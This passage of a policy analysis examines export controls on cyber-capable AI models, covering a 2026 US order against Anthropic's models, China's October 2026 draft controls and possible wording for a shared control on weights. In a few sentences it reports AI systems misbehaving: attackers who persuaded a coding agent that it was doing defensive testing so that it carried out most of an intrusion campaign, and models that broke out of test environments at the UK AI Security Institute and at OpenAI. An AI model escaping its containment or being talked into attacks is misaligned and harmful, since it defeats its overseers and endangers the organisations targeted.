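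Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that the order would deprive defenders of one of their best tools and do little to hinder attackers. It says the researchers' successful requests were ones that defenders make every day when they find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, so a developer cannot remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at defence. It adds that other capable models have the same ability, including foreign and open-weight models that US export controls cannot reach, and predicts that many of these will match Fable and Mythos within months.

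She compared the order on Anthropic's models to Wassenaar's 2013 wording, which had accidentally put defensive work under export control until she and others won exemptions. She thought the order had the same unintended effect and concluded, "We can't export control our way to cyber resilience." She also recalled the 1990s T-shirts on which opponents of encryption controls printed a few lines of code and a notice that the shirt was a munition.

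An unnamed source told Axios, in a remark that Kahn quotes, that administration officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have made the dispute worse. Her politics do not affect what the Amazon report contains. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, although her description of the findings broadly matches the company's later account, except that she described the exploit code as scripts for testing repairs.

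### How well the comparison holds

Moussouris was right that a fix would have a drawback. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If that figure is accurate, her claim that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour was too strong. The benefit of blocking is less clear, because blocked Fable 5 requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

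Her claim that offence and defence cannot be separated is most convincing for a single flaw. If an explanation is clear enough for a programmer to fix a bug, an attacker can use it to find the bug. Her claim is less convincing for a long attack, where a model links several exploits and moves through a network by itself. Anthropic treats requests to build such chains as clearly harmful and sets its filters accordingly. However, penetration testers do this work with permission, which a filter cannot verify from the request alone.

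Lutnick's exemption of 26 June resembled the Wassenaar exemptions of 2017 in that it depended on which organisation was using Mythos 5 rather than on what the model could do.

Both the 2015 draft and the 2026 order restricted routine defensive work and affected foreign staff in American offices. They were otherwise quite different.

| | US draft of 2015 on intrusion software | US order of June 2026 |
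|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Every exporter of the listed items | Anthropic |
| What needed a licence | Sending tools or know-how abroad, or sharing know-how with most foreign staff | Any foreign person's access to two models |
| Notice | Two months of public comment | 90 minutes by telephone, then a letter |
| Practical effect | None, because BIS never made it final | Both models went offline worldwide |
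| Time to correction | More than six years, until the rule of 2021 | 18 days |

Lutnick could correct the order quickly because, unlike the Wassenaar members, he did not need anyone else's consent. But the Wassenaar text was public, so its critics could propose better wording. Commerce published no definition or capability threshold with its order, so critics had no text to correct, and the next developer cannot tell from the order what the limit is.

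The other important difference is that no weights left the United States. Anthropic could shut foreign users out, and let them back in, because it controlled all access to the model. The order could not have worked on a model whose weights were already public. The order also harmed defenders by cutting off remote use, so Moussouris's objection is weaker against a control on weights alone, such as 4E091.

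### How allies reacted

Lutnick's order treated Britain and France the same as China, whose users Anthropic already excluded. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, was evaluating the models at the time and was among those that lost access.

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that others can unplug a country that depends on them for its technology. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead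 of building the country's own AI capacity.

Nolan reports that the shutdown intensified calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure under a country's own control. Washington would need partners for any shared control on AI, and those governments had just seen it cut off their hospitals and their testing institute without warning.

### The threat of further letters

OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let the government approve or reject certain customers. The executive order's scheme was still voluntary, but one person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because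 companies would not want to cross the White House.

Kessler said much the same to the House committee in July. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. BIS does not publish these letters, so it could send another to an AI developer without the public finding out, unless the developer had to shut down a popular product.

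Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff to help test them. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which would make it easier to comply with a future order without cutting off Americans. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control list entry with technical parameters, so that all developers would know which capabilities concern the government.

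## China's October 2026 draft controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, four months after the letter to Anthropic, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Unlike the letter, the announcement is a public list of technologies with thresholds. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. The AI additions cover the weights of the largest models and, separately, tools that use AI to attack computers. China is not a Wassenaar member, so no other government had to agree to the wording.

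### The catalogue and the duty to register

The catalogue dates from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and free trade in technology became the general rule. It listed the exceptions, which were at first ordinary commercial technologies with no bearing on security, according to *On China's Export Controls on Manufacturing Technology for EV Battery Cathode Materials* (2025) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls. The catalogue is based on China's Foreign Trade Law, whereas the recent restrictions on rare earths are based mainly on the Export Control Law. Officials added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

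The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and has a much longer list of those that need an export licence, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministries want to add 40 items, banning the export of 14 and requiring licences for 26. They would ban the export of 6 of the new AI items and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *Revising the Technology Export Catalogue (Part One)* (2026).

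The bans and licences are only proposals, but a registration duty applied at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the 40 technologies with the Ministry of Commerce before making it, including transfers already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The company must state the recipient, the technology's intended use and the value of the deal. It decides for itself whether the list covers its technology.

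The 2015 US draft on intrusion software imposed no obligations while officials collected comments. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no earlier revision of the Chinese catalogue came with an interim duty like this one, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license. It also links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

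### Three thresholds for large models

Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are in effect its weights;
- its capability has reached a "global leading" level.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The American entry 4E091, which had the same threshold in operations, covered only weights.

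The first condition would not yet cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs in China used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Counting parameters suits Chinese models better than counting training operations. Developers who are short of computing power often use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network processes each token (fragment of text). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. By the formula BIS published for a simple network, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 175 trillion tokens, while a model that used all 2.4 trillion weights every time would get there after 7 trillion. Three other Chinese models exceed two trillion parameters (Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max), and Alibaba plans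 models of five to ten trillion. However, a developer could avoid the limit by choosing a number of parameters just below it.

A model reaches the "global leading" level if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or something else. A small model built for hacking, which 4E091 would have missed, might need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for cybersecurity. So might a mediocre model that is popular because it is cheap, or one that stands out only for safety. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that existing rankings often differ. An exporter would find this condition about as hard to apply as "specially designed".

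The ministries also propose a test based on training data. They would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and require licences for models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The controls would apply to exports of the weights even if the data stayed in China. A model would be exempt from this test if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met conditions on safety and on what the model can reproduce. The Straits Times describes the important-data test and the two-trillion-parameter threshold as a combined condition, but JT&N and ChinaTalk treat them as separate.

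BIS wrote 4E091 to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese thresholds mainly protect intellectual property, and that the entries on cyber attack are among those that mainly protect the state. *Whom Does China's Tighter Export Catalogue Target?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, welcomes the list as a way to protect technologies in which China leads and as a counterweight to American chip controls. The list also includes solar panels, which fits that reading.

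### The ban on attack tools

The Commerce Ministry told journalists that the banned items include technology for "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation", according to ITHome's *Commerce Ministry Responds on Plan to Add AI and Other Technologies* (2026). Mutation presumably means altering malicious code so that security software no longer recognises it. JT&N says the ban also covers AI-assisted network attacks, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for certain highly sensitive settings. It says the conditions on use refer to critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

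JT&N paraphrases the entries, so a comparison with the 2013 controls can cover their elements but not their exact wording.

| Element | Wassenaar text of 2013 | Chinese draft, as the ministry and JT&N describe it |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Generates, operates, delivers or communicates with intrusion software | Generates or mutates malicious code, or assists a network attack |
| Getting past defences | The intrusion software avoids monitoring tools or defeats protective countermeasures | Part of the ministry's reason for the ban: the technology could bypass "national security defences" |
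| Effect on the victim | Takes or changes data, or makes a program run outside instructions | Covered by the word "malicious" |
| Target | Any computer or network-capable device | Critical infrastructure, defence industry and core government systems |
| Role of AI | None | Required |
| Link to the purpose | "Specially designed or modified" | Possibly whether the system is specially or mainly for a sensitive setting |
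| Consequence | A licence, which each state grants or refuses | A ban |

Both texts control the tools that make malware but not the malware itself. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology, so a Chinese researcher could apparently still email a malware sample abroad.

A ban on "malicious" code would not cover hot-patching and jailbreaking, which met Wassenaar's 2013 definition of intrusion software, but officials would have to judge intent. Judging by the ministry's and JT&N's descriptions, the Chinese wording does not solve the problem that Bratus and colleagues raised about exploit generators, which write the same code for defenders and attackers.

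The list of targets leaves out the people the 2013 controls were supposed to protect. FinSpy on a dissident's phone meets the Wassenaar definition, but a private phone is not critical infrastructure, a defence system or a government network. It is also unclear from the ministry's phrase whether the ban concerns China's own systems or those of any state, although a tool that can attack one country's power grid can often attack another's.

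The ministry's answers also describe the generation of malicious code differently, as "AI-driven" in one and as driven "autonomously" by AI in another. If autonomy is part of the test, the ban would not cover a tool that writes malware one piece at a time at a programmer's request.

The entry that matters for defensive work is AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministries propose licensing this technology, which JT&N explains serves both defence and attack, rather than banning it. Like the Wassenaar text before 2017, the draft as described has no exemption for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The ministry promised easier terms for exports of restricted technology in public health emergencies, humanitarian relief and joint research abroad, but did not mention cyber attacks. A Chinese company could probably report a flaw that its tool had found, because the report is a result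 of the technology rather than the technology itself. But it would need a licence to send the tool to a foreign electricity company that wanted to search its own network for flaws.

### Public weights, publication and remote access

Announcement 48 excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, but its weights are public, so people abroad can keep copying them. The controls could still apply to what Moonshot has kept private, such as its training methods. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

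Publishing a new model that meets a threshold would count as an export, but the ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so in most cases a developer could publish as soon as it had filed. The Wassenaar exclusion requires no filing, whereas China would require one just before publication, the last point at which any government can still act. The filing's value as a safeguard depends on whether officials would ever refuse a licence, and the ministry gave no grounds for refusal in its answers.

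The interim registration seems to work the same way. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration*, a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

No licence, automatic or otherwise, is available for a banned technology. If officials decided that a general-purpose model was a tool for generating malicious code, its developer could not legally publish the weights.

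The draft treats remote access the opposite way from the American order of June 2026. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The bank in São Paulo that wanted an American model could use a restricted Chinese one over the internet without either side needing a licence. It could also use a lightweight version on its own devices, though JT&N warns that the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail. If the bank wanted the full weights for its own servers, the developer would need a licence. If the developer ran the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, it would still be exporting, but could get an automatic licence.

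In these answers the ministry referred only to large models in the restricted category. It did not say whether a foreign customer could log in to a banned attack tool on a server in China.

### How Chinese developers changed their releases

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive and better defensive abilities after the announcement. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, although Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open-weight models. Ding and Anderson give no test scores, so the size of the reductions is unknown.

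The draft gives developers a reason to train models that cannot write attack code, since such models are unlikely to fall under the ban. Unlike a filter, this inability remains when the weights are published. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyber attacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk.

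There were other pressures in the same direction. Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, two months before the draft, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Moonshot had its own reason for caution because Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Early in November China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

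The draft controls explain Alibaba's decision least well. The ministry had promised automatic licences for open-source releases, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had just shown that a company could register and publish. Alibaba may have feared that officials would treat a strong model as a banned tool, or it may have wanted to sell access to a model that competitors would otherwise run for free.

### The consultation, and a control written alone

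The comment period ended on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still called the rules a draft two days later. Earlier revisions took months to become final. The ministries opened comments on battery technology on 2 January 2025 and adopted the change on 15 July. A draft from the end of 2022 became final in December 2023, after officials had narrowed or clarified some of its entries on advanced technology in response to industry (Duan, Lu and colleagues, *Changing with the Times*, 2024). At that pace, the AI entries would become final between spring and autumn 2027, and exporters would have to register until then.

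China can correct its text in months, without persuading 41 other governments. But foreign companies and researchers can only send comments, and China does not take part in the exchange of notices about refused licenses among Wassenaar members. A buyer whom China refuses can look for a similar tool elsewhere, and China need not tell Germany or Japan when it licenses a sale that either has refused. The United States formally dropped its own control on weights four days after the Chinese comment period closed.

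The ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The offer did not require members to adopt equivalent controls, whereas the American licence exception of September 2024 rewarded countries for doing so.

It also said that the revision was routine and did not target any country, and that China wanted to work with others against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The United States and China had launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI in September. The News' *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports both the talks and the draft, but there is no public sign that the two governments discussed the controls.

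## What a shared control on cyber-capable weights would have to settle

No group of governments appears to have agreed on controls for the weights of AI models that can attack computers. But governments have tried most of the possible designs for such controls, either on spyware or on AI models.

| Control | What it covers | Test | Exemptions | Who decides | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
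| Wassenaar entries, 2013 | Tools for making, directing or delivering intrusion software, and know-how for developing it | Function, plus "specially designed" | Public and retail software; since 2017, disclosure and incident response | All members, by consensus | 4 years |
| US draft, 2015 | The same items | The same, with default refusal for rootkits and zero-days | Public software, but not retail software | BIS | 6 years 5 months |
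| EU catch-all, 2021 | Unlisted surveillance tools | End use (repression or serious abuses) | Tools not designed for covert surveillance | National licensing offices | No reported use by September 2025 |
| EU 500 series, 2025 | Quantum computers, advanced chips and other items | Mostly technical thresholds | Items below the thresholds | EU states and the Commission | 1 year, for quantum know-how |
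| US entry 4E091, 2025 | Weights of closed models | 10²⁶ training operations | Public weights, and closed models weaker than the best public one | BIS | Rescinded after 22 months, never enforced |
| US order, June 2026 | Foreign persons' access to two models | None published | For Mythos 5, trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks | Commerce Secretary | 18 days |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Core technology of large models; AI attack tools | Operations, parameters or ranking; purpose for attack tools | Public technology; automatic licences for open-source releases | Two ministries | Still a draft in mid-November |

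BIS took longer to replace its own draft than the Wassenaar members took to amend their text, though it spent part of that time waiting for them. The number of governments involved therefore does not by itself explain how long each correction took.

Slow correction would damage a control on AI models more, because the models change so quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Members who wrote a definition at the start of that period would have faced quite different models after one or two annual plenaries.

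### Weights, access or outputs

Governments could try to control a model's output, such as exploit code, because that is what attackers use. This would reopen the dispute over the 2013 entries. The Wassenaar members left exploit code off their list, and in 2017 they exempted explanations of a flaw sent to whoever is fixing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that unpublished exploits are also outside the American entries. A control on outputs would require licences for this material, and officials could not tell whether a person or a model had written an exploit.

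Governments could instead control access, as Lutnick's order did. In its 2022 FAQs, BIS had kept to its older position that running penetration-testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the regulations do not control services. The order departed from that position, so every government in a shared control on access would have to adopt the same new meaning of "export" in its own law.

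The best argument for controlling access is that attackers already use models remotely. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the operators built a program around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. No weights left Anthropic, so a control on weights would not have stopped the campaign.

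Anthropic was able to notice the campaign because the model ran on its computers. If the attackers had held a copy of the weights, nobody would have been monitoring how they used the model. This is the main reason to control the weights themselves.

Governments would then have to decide whether to treat weights as "software" or "technology". Kolja Brockmann writes in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI that AI models may count as either, and that many states are unsure how to apply the existing standards to them. Neither category fits well. The Wassenaar list defines software as programs, meaning instructions for a computer, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. The list's examples of technology include "models, formulae, tables", and Brockmann thinks the category could conceivably include trained models. A file of weights is literally a large table, but the drafters were presumably thinking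 of engineering models.

Whether members class weights as software or technology affects which exports need a licence. If weights are software, a licence depends on whether someone "specially designed" or modified them for a listed purpose, and the 2017 exemptions for disclosure and incident response do not apply. If they are technology, they must be "required" for a listed item, the 2017 exemptions do apply, and an American company may need a licence before a foreign employee can work with the file. BIS put its 2025 entry for weights in the technology section. If Germany chose technology and Italy chose software, a company in Munich could send weights abroad to respond to a cyber attack while its competitor in Milan waited for a licence. The members could avoid this by listing weights as a separate item with its own notes.

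### Rewriting the intrusion software entry for weights

The members would probably find it easiest to adapt wording they have already accepted. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reproduces the amended entries as the United States adopted them. With weights in place of software, entry 4.D.4 might read:

> "Weights" of an AI model "specially designed", trained or modified for the generation, command and control, or delivery of "intrusion software".

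The entry would not cover a general coding model, because nobody specially designed it for intrusion. Its developer trained it on large amounts of text and code to help programmers, and it can write exploits because that takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing bugs. The entry would also not cover far more capable models. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser by itself, but the company sells its models for general work.

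A model fine-tuned to write exploits would need a licence, because fine-tuning is a modification. The entry would apply even to a small model that was not very good. It would also apply to a company that fine-tunes a model to prove that flaws in its clients' software are dangerous. Bratus and colleagues objected to the same problem with exploit generators in 2014.

An agent program gives a model tools, passes it tasks and acts on its answers. It contains no weights, so the new entry would not cover it, but the existing entry might if the program's purpose is to direct exploits. If a program directs intrusion software but is also intrusion software itself, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats it only as intrusion software, which is not on the list. An agent program on the attacker's own server could need a licence, while one that installs itself on the victim's computer and runs the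 attack from there might not. In any case, the tools in the campaign that Anthropic detected were unsophisticated and largely open-source, so another attacker could rebuild them.

An open-weight release would be exempt because the weights are in the public domain.

"Specially designed" worked reasonably well for FinFisher because its makers built it for one purpose. A general model's dangerous ability is a by-product of training for something else, so the adapted entry would require a licence for a weak specialist model but not for a much stronger general one. Borrowing from the encryption rules would not help either. According to Akin Gump, those rules release some items from control based on their "primary function", and a general coding model could qualify because its primary function is writing ordinary software.

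Brockmann suggests looking for intent in how a developer built the model. Officials can learn little from the basic learning algorithms, since almost every developer uses them. They can learn more from the training data, because people select and label it with a goal in mind. He notes that many arms producers curate their own data or commission it, which makes classification easier. A data set of ten thousand labelled exploits would be good evidence of the intent behind a model fine-tuned on it, but much weaker evidence if the developer had mixed the exploits into trillions of words of general text. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

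### Testing what the model can do

The alternative is to drop the question of purpose and measure ability. A simple version might read:

> "Weights", not "in the public domain", of an AI model that completes the test network described in the Technical Note in at least 50 of 100 attempts, with the developer's filters off and no human help.

The two wordings give different results for the four items.

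| Item | Adapted 2017 wording | Measured wording |
|---|---|---|
| General coding model | Not covered | Covered if it reaches the threshold |
| Model fine-tuned to write exploits | Covered, however weak | Covered if it reaches the threshold |
| Agent program | Not covered; the existing software entry may apply | Not covered; the existing software entry may apply |
| Open-weight release | Exempt | Exempt |

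Governments already run tests of this kind. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment that used a 32-step task on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts with their safeguards switched off.

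Ten attempts would be too few for a legal threshold. If a model succeeds in six of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so its developer could fairly deny that it had reached half. With 100 attempts, the uncertainty falls to about ten percentage points either way. The NCSC put the cost of a full attempt on its own simulated network at about £65, so 100 attempts might cost around £6,500. That figure excludes the cost of building the network, but it is still very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

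Deciding what to test is harder. A model might write excellent browser exploits but fail to move through a corporate network, so a test of network attacks alone would miss it. The 32-step network was weakly defended, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-defended company. A developer could also submit its model with a poor agent program, so the Technical Note would have to let the licensing authority choose the program or run the test itself.

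A government could use the number of training operations to choose which models to test, and end use to decide whether to grant a licence. Judging end use is more practical for weights than it was for bug reports, because a developer sends its weights to a few data centres and customers rather than to thousands of correspondents. Enforcement would still be difficult, and Brockmann expects authorities to need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. He recommends that states specify which end uses of AI should trigger controls and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

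Foreign open-weight models limit what any of these tests could achieve. In the joint assessment in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the network once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap real but narrowing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) writes that the Chinese company Z.ai has publicly deployed products with abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* is more cautious, predicting that the best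 Chinese models will stay behind Mythos 5 in the near term, but it cites reports that they do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives users an alternative supply that American export controls cannot reach. A shared control could therefore only delay access to abilities beyond those of the best public model, and its members would have to raise the threshold as public models improved.

### Defenders and the single file

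The 2017 exemptions let people share dangerous information with those repairing the damage. They are tolerable partly because a bug report concerns one flaw. Once the manufacturer has fixed that flaw and users have updated, the report is of little use to an attacker, so sending it to the wrong person does limited harm. Model weights remain useful for attacking other networks, and a hospital's copy has the same capabilities as an intelligence agency's.

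BIS has already extended the idea from information to tools through its licence exception ACE, and its FAQs explain how officials judge a recipient's purpose. BIS counts system administrators, bug bounty organisers and computer emergency teams among those responsible for repairs. For training courses, it asks who is attending and why, what they will receive and how they will use it. A company can lose the exception just because officials from a country of concern attend a session.

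An exporter can give a reasonable answer to these questions about a course or a single incident. They are much harder to answer about weights, because the recipient can use them for something else once the emergency is over. A note for weights would therefore need conditions that the 2017 notes lack:

> Note: This entry does not apply to transfers to an organisation responsible for repairing the affected systems, if the organisation keeps the "weights" on isolated machines under agreed security measures and deletes them when the work ends.

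Inspectors could check the machines but could not be sure that nobody had made another copy. The control would also be only as strong as the least secure organisation that qualified.

Most defenders do not need the weights themselves. A French analyst helping Seoul with a hospital worm could query a model on its developer's servers and send the Korean team her findings under the existing exemption, while the developer kept the weights. Some organisations would need the weights because they cannot use a remote model, either because their networks are cut off from the internet or because they will not reveal their weaknesses to a foreign company.

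This solution works only if defenders can rely on remote access. After the shutdown of June 2026, a foreign hospital or emergency team has good reason to want its own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, and the United States could offer such guarantees in return for a control on weights. They also recommend that these states run models on their own infrastructure, which requires open weights or licensed copies. A strict control on weights would make that harder.

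### Who would have to agree

Russia could block a Wassenaar entry on weights, as it reportedly has for other emerging technologies. American interest in the Arrangement has also declined. In a June 2026 SIPRI backgrounder, Bromley and Maletta write that the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and cut back contact with foreign governments. Experts in Vienna could still draft an entry for governments to adopt outside the Arrangement, as happened with quantum computers and chips.

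A smaller group already exists. On 15 November 2026 the United States announced the San Francisco Declaration, which it had signed with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the signatories promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technologies that could give a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration's definition of sensitive technology, quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), includes software and knowledge, so it probably covers weights. But the declaration is not a control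 list, and none of these reports mentions a licence requirement.

Six of the ten signatories are Wassenaar members, and Russia is not a signatory. Five of the United States' nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were outside the 18 places whose companies could receive weights under the 2025 US rule. The United States would have to decide whether it now trusts those five with the weights.

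Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Ya Libnan republished the Axios report as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

This group's weakness is that only one member is a major producer of models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the most capable models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China. The other nine governments would mostly control American weights held in their data centres. That is worth doing, because a copy in Qatar is as complete as one in California, but it would not affect Chinese weights. CSIS reports a suggestion for small regimes modelled on the G7 that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, and these would have the same weakness. Such a group suits chips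 better, since several of those countries make the equipment or components.

An arrangement with China would cover nearly all the producers. China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members worried about its proliferation record, and Beijing then lost interest. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing the application, though they concede this is "highly challenging" at present. Chinese membership would bring in the second main producer, but it would also give Beijing a veto, making China a second government likely to block entries aimed at it.

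Direct talks between the two producers have made little progress. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that an emergency channel for AI incidents, discussed by officials in September, was not yet operating in mid-November. The two sides planned to discuss ways to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing them would help prepare for a control based on measured ability, because each government would need to trust the other's scores. But when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they showed no signs of narrowing their differences on AI, according to The Standard's *Trump's personalized diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026).

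Published proposals mostly come from researchers, and few concern weights directly. Brockmann suggests adding specific sensitive AI technologies to the Wassenaar or EU control lists, but his example is facial recognition. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats Wassenaar as a possible starting point for governing computing power, but argues that the regime would have to be much stronger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting weights, which it compares to encryption rather than centrifuges because anyone can distribute them instantly. It recommends building controls into chips instead. Several parties would have to agree to activate a restriction, and the powers would lapse unless governments renewed them.

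Chips are easier to trace than files. But chip controls would not affect someone who already has the weights and enough ordinary chips until controllable chips had replaced the old ones, which could take years. None of these proposals contains a draft entry for the weights of models that can attack computers.

### What has changed since 2013

Frontier AI has far fewer producers than spyware, and officials already know who they are. Brockmann worries that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters, but this is hardly true of OpenAI or Anthropic. Licensing would therefore be easier than it was for intrusion software, but agreeing on a control would be harder than in 2013 because the two most important states, the United States and China, are rivals and China is outside the Arrangement.

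The cost of training also helps make a control on weights effective. A buyer refused spyware could hire programmers to write something similar, but few can train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training a frontier model costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. They also say that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models. However, anyone who obtains the weights can adapt them for a small fraction of the original training cost.

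Theft makes model weights harder to control than spyware. A stolen copy of FinFisher's spyware was of little use without the seller's help, but a stolen model can be run without the developer's help by anyone with the necessary chips. A licence requirement restrains companies that want to sell weights but doesn't stop theft. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from what it believed was an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' weights. A control on weights would need security rules for everyone who stores them, which the Wassenaar entries have never included. The 2025 US rule had such rules for companies abroad.

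Models also lose their lead quickly, which makes a control less costly for developers. If public models catch up within a year or two, the developer loses some foreign sales for that time, and the government can then lift the restriction. But by the time the Wassenaar members had agreed an entry, the model that prompted it might be obsolete. Tying the threshold to the best public model, as BIS did, would let it rise without a vote. An expiry date would similarly make bad wording easier to remove. Because Wassenaar works by consensus, one member can keep a bad permanent entry in place, but a temporary entry would lapse unless every member agreed to renew it. Russia could therefore end the control by refusing to renew it, so an expiry date would suit a smaller group better than Wassenaar.
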